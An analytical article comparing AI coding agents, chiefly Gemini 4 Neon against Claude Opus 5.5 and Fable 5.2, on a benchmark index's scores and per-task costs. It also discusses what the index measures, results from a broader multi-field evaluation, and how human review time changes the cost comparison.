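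Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave these results:

| Coding agent | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon in Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 in Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

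A one-point lead is too small to mean much, but Google's models and harness together had matched Anthropic's best models on this index at about half the cost. This was ten months after Dogan said that Google was working on both.

Carbon's score fell from 59 in October to 55 in November, apparently because Artificial Analysis had moved to newer versions of its tests. Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58, so the gap between them stayed at about three points. Neon's 59 is therefore a real improvement on Carbon, even though it matches Carbon's October score.

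The index averages three benchmarks with equal weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. One has 132 software engineering tasks, another has 66 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, and the third has 124 technical questions about software, so answering questions makes up a third of the score. None is designed to measure whether an agent can produce a sensible architecture from a short description, which is what impressed Dogan.

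Google's models did less well on a broader test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4, against 10.9 for Carbon and 10.1 for Neon. Kan and colleagues admit they were wrong to predict Gemini's demise earlier in the year, but still consider it decisively behind in nearly all these fields. Their overall ranking is a poor guide to which model makes the best coding agent, because software engineering is only one of the 11 fields and they describe Astra as bad at it despite its first place overall.

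Neon's cost advantage may also shrink in practice, because the index counts only what a customer pays to use the model. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends six minutes checking each result, that adds $10 to every task, bringing the cost to $16.86 for Neon, $22.61 for Opus 5.5 and $25.47 for Fable 5.2. Neon is then 25 percent cheaper than Opus 5.5, compared with 46 percent in the index, and a few extra minutes spent correcting Neon's work would remove the difference.
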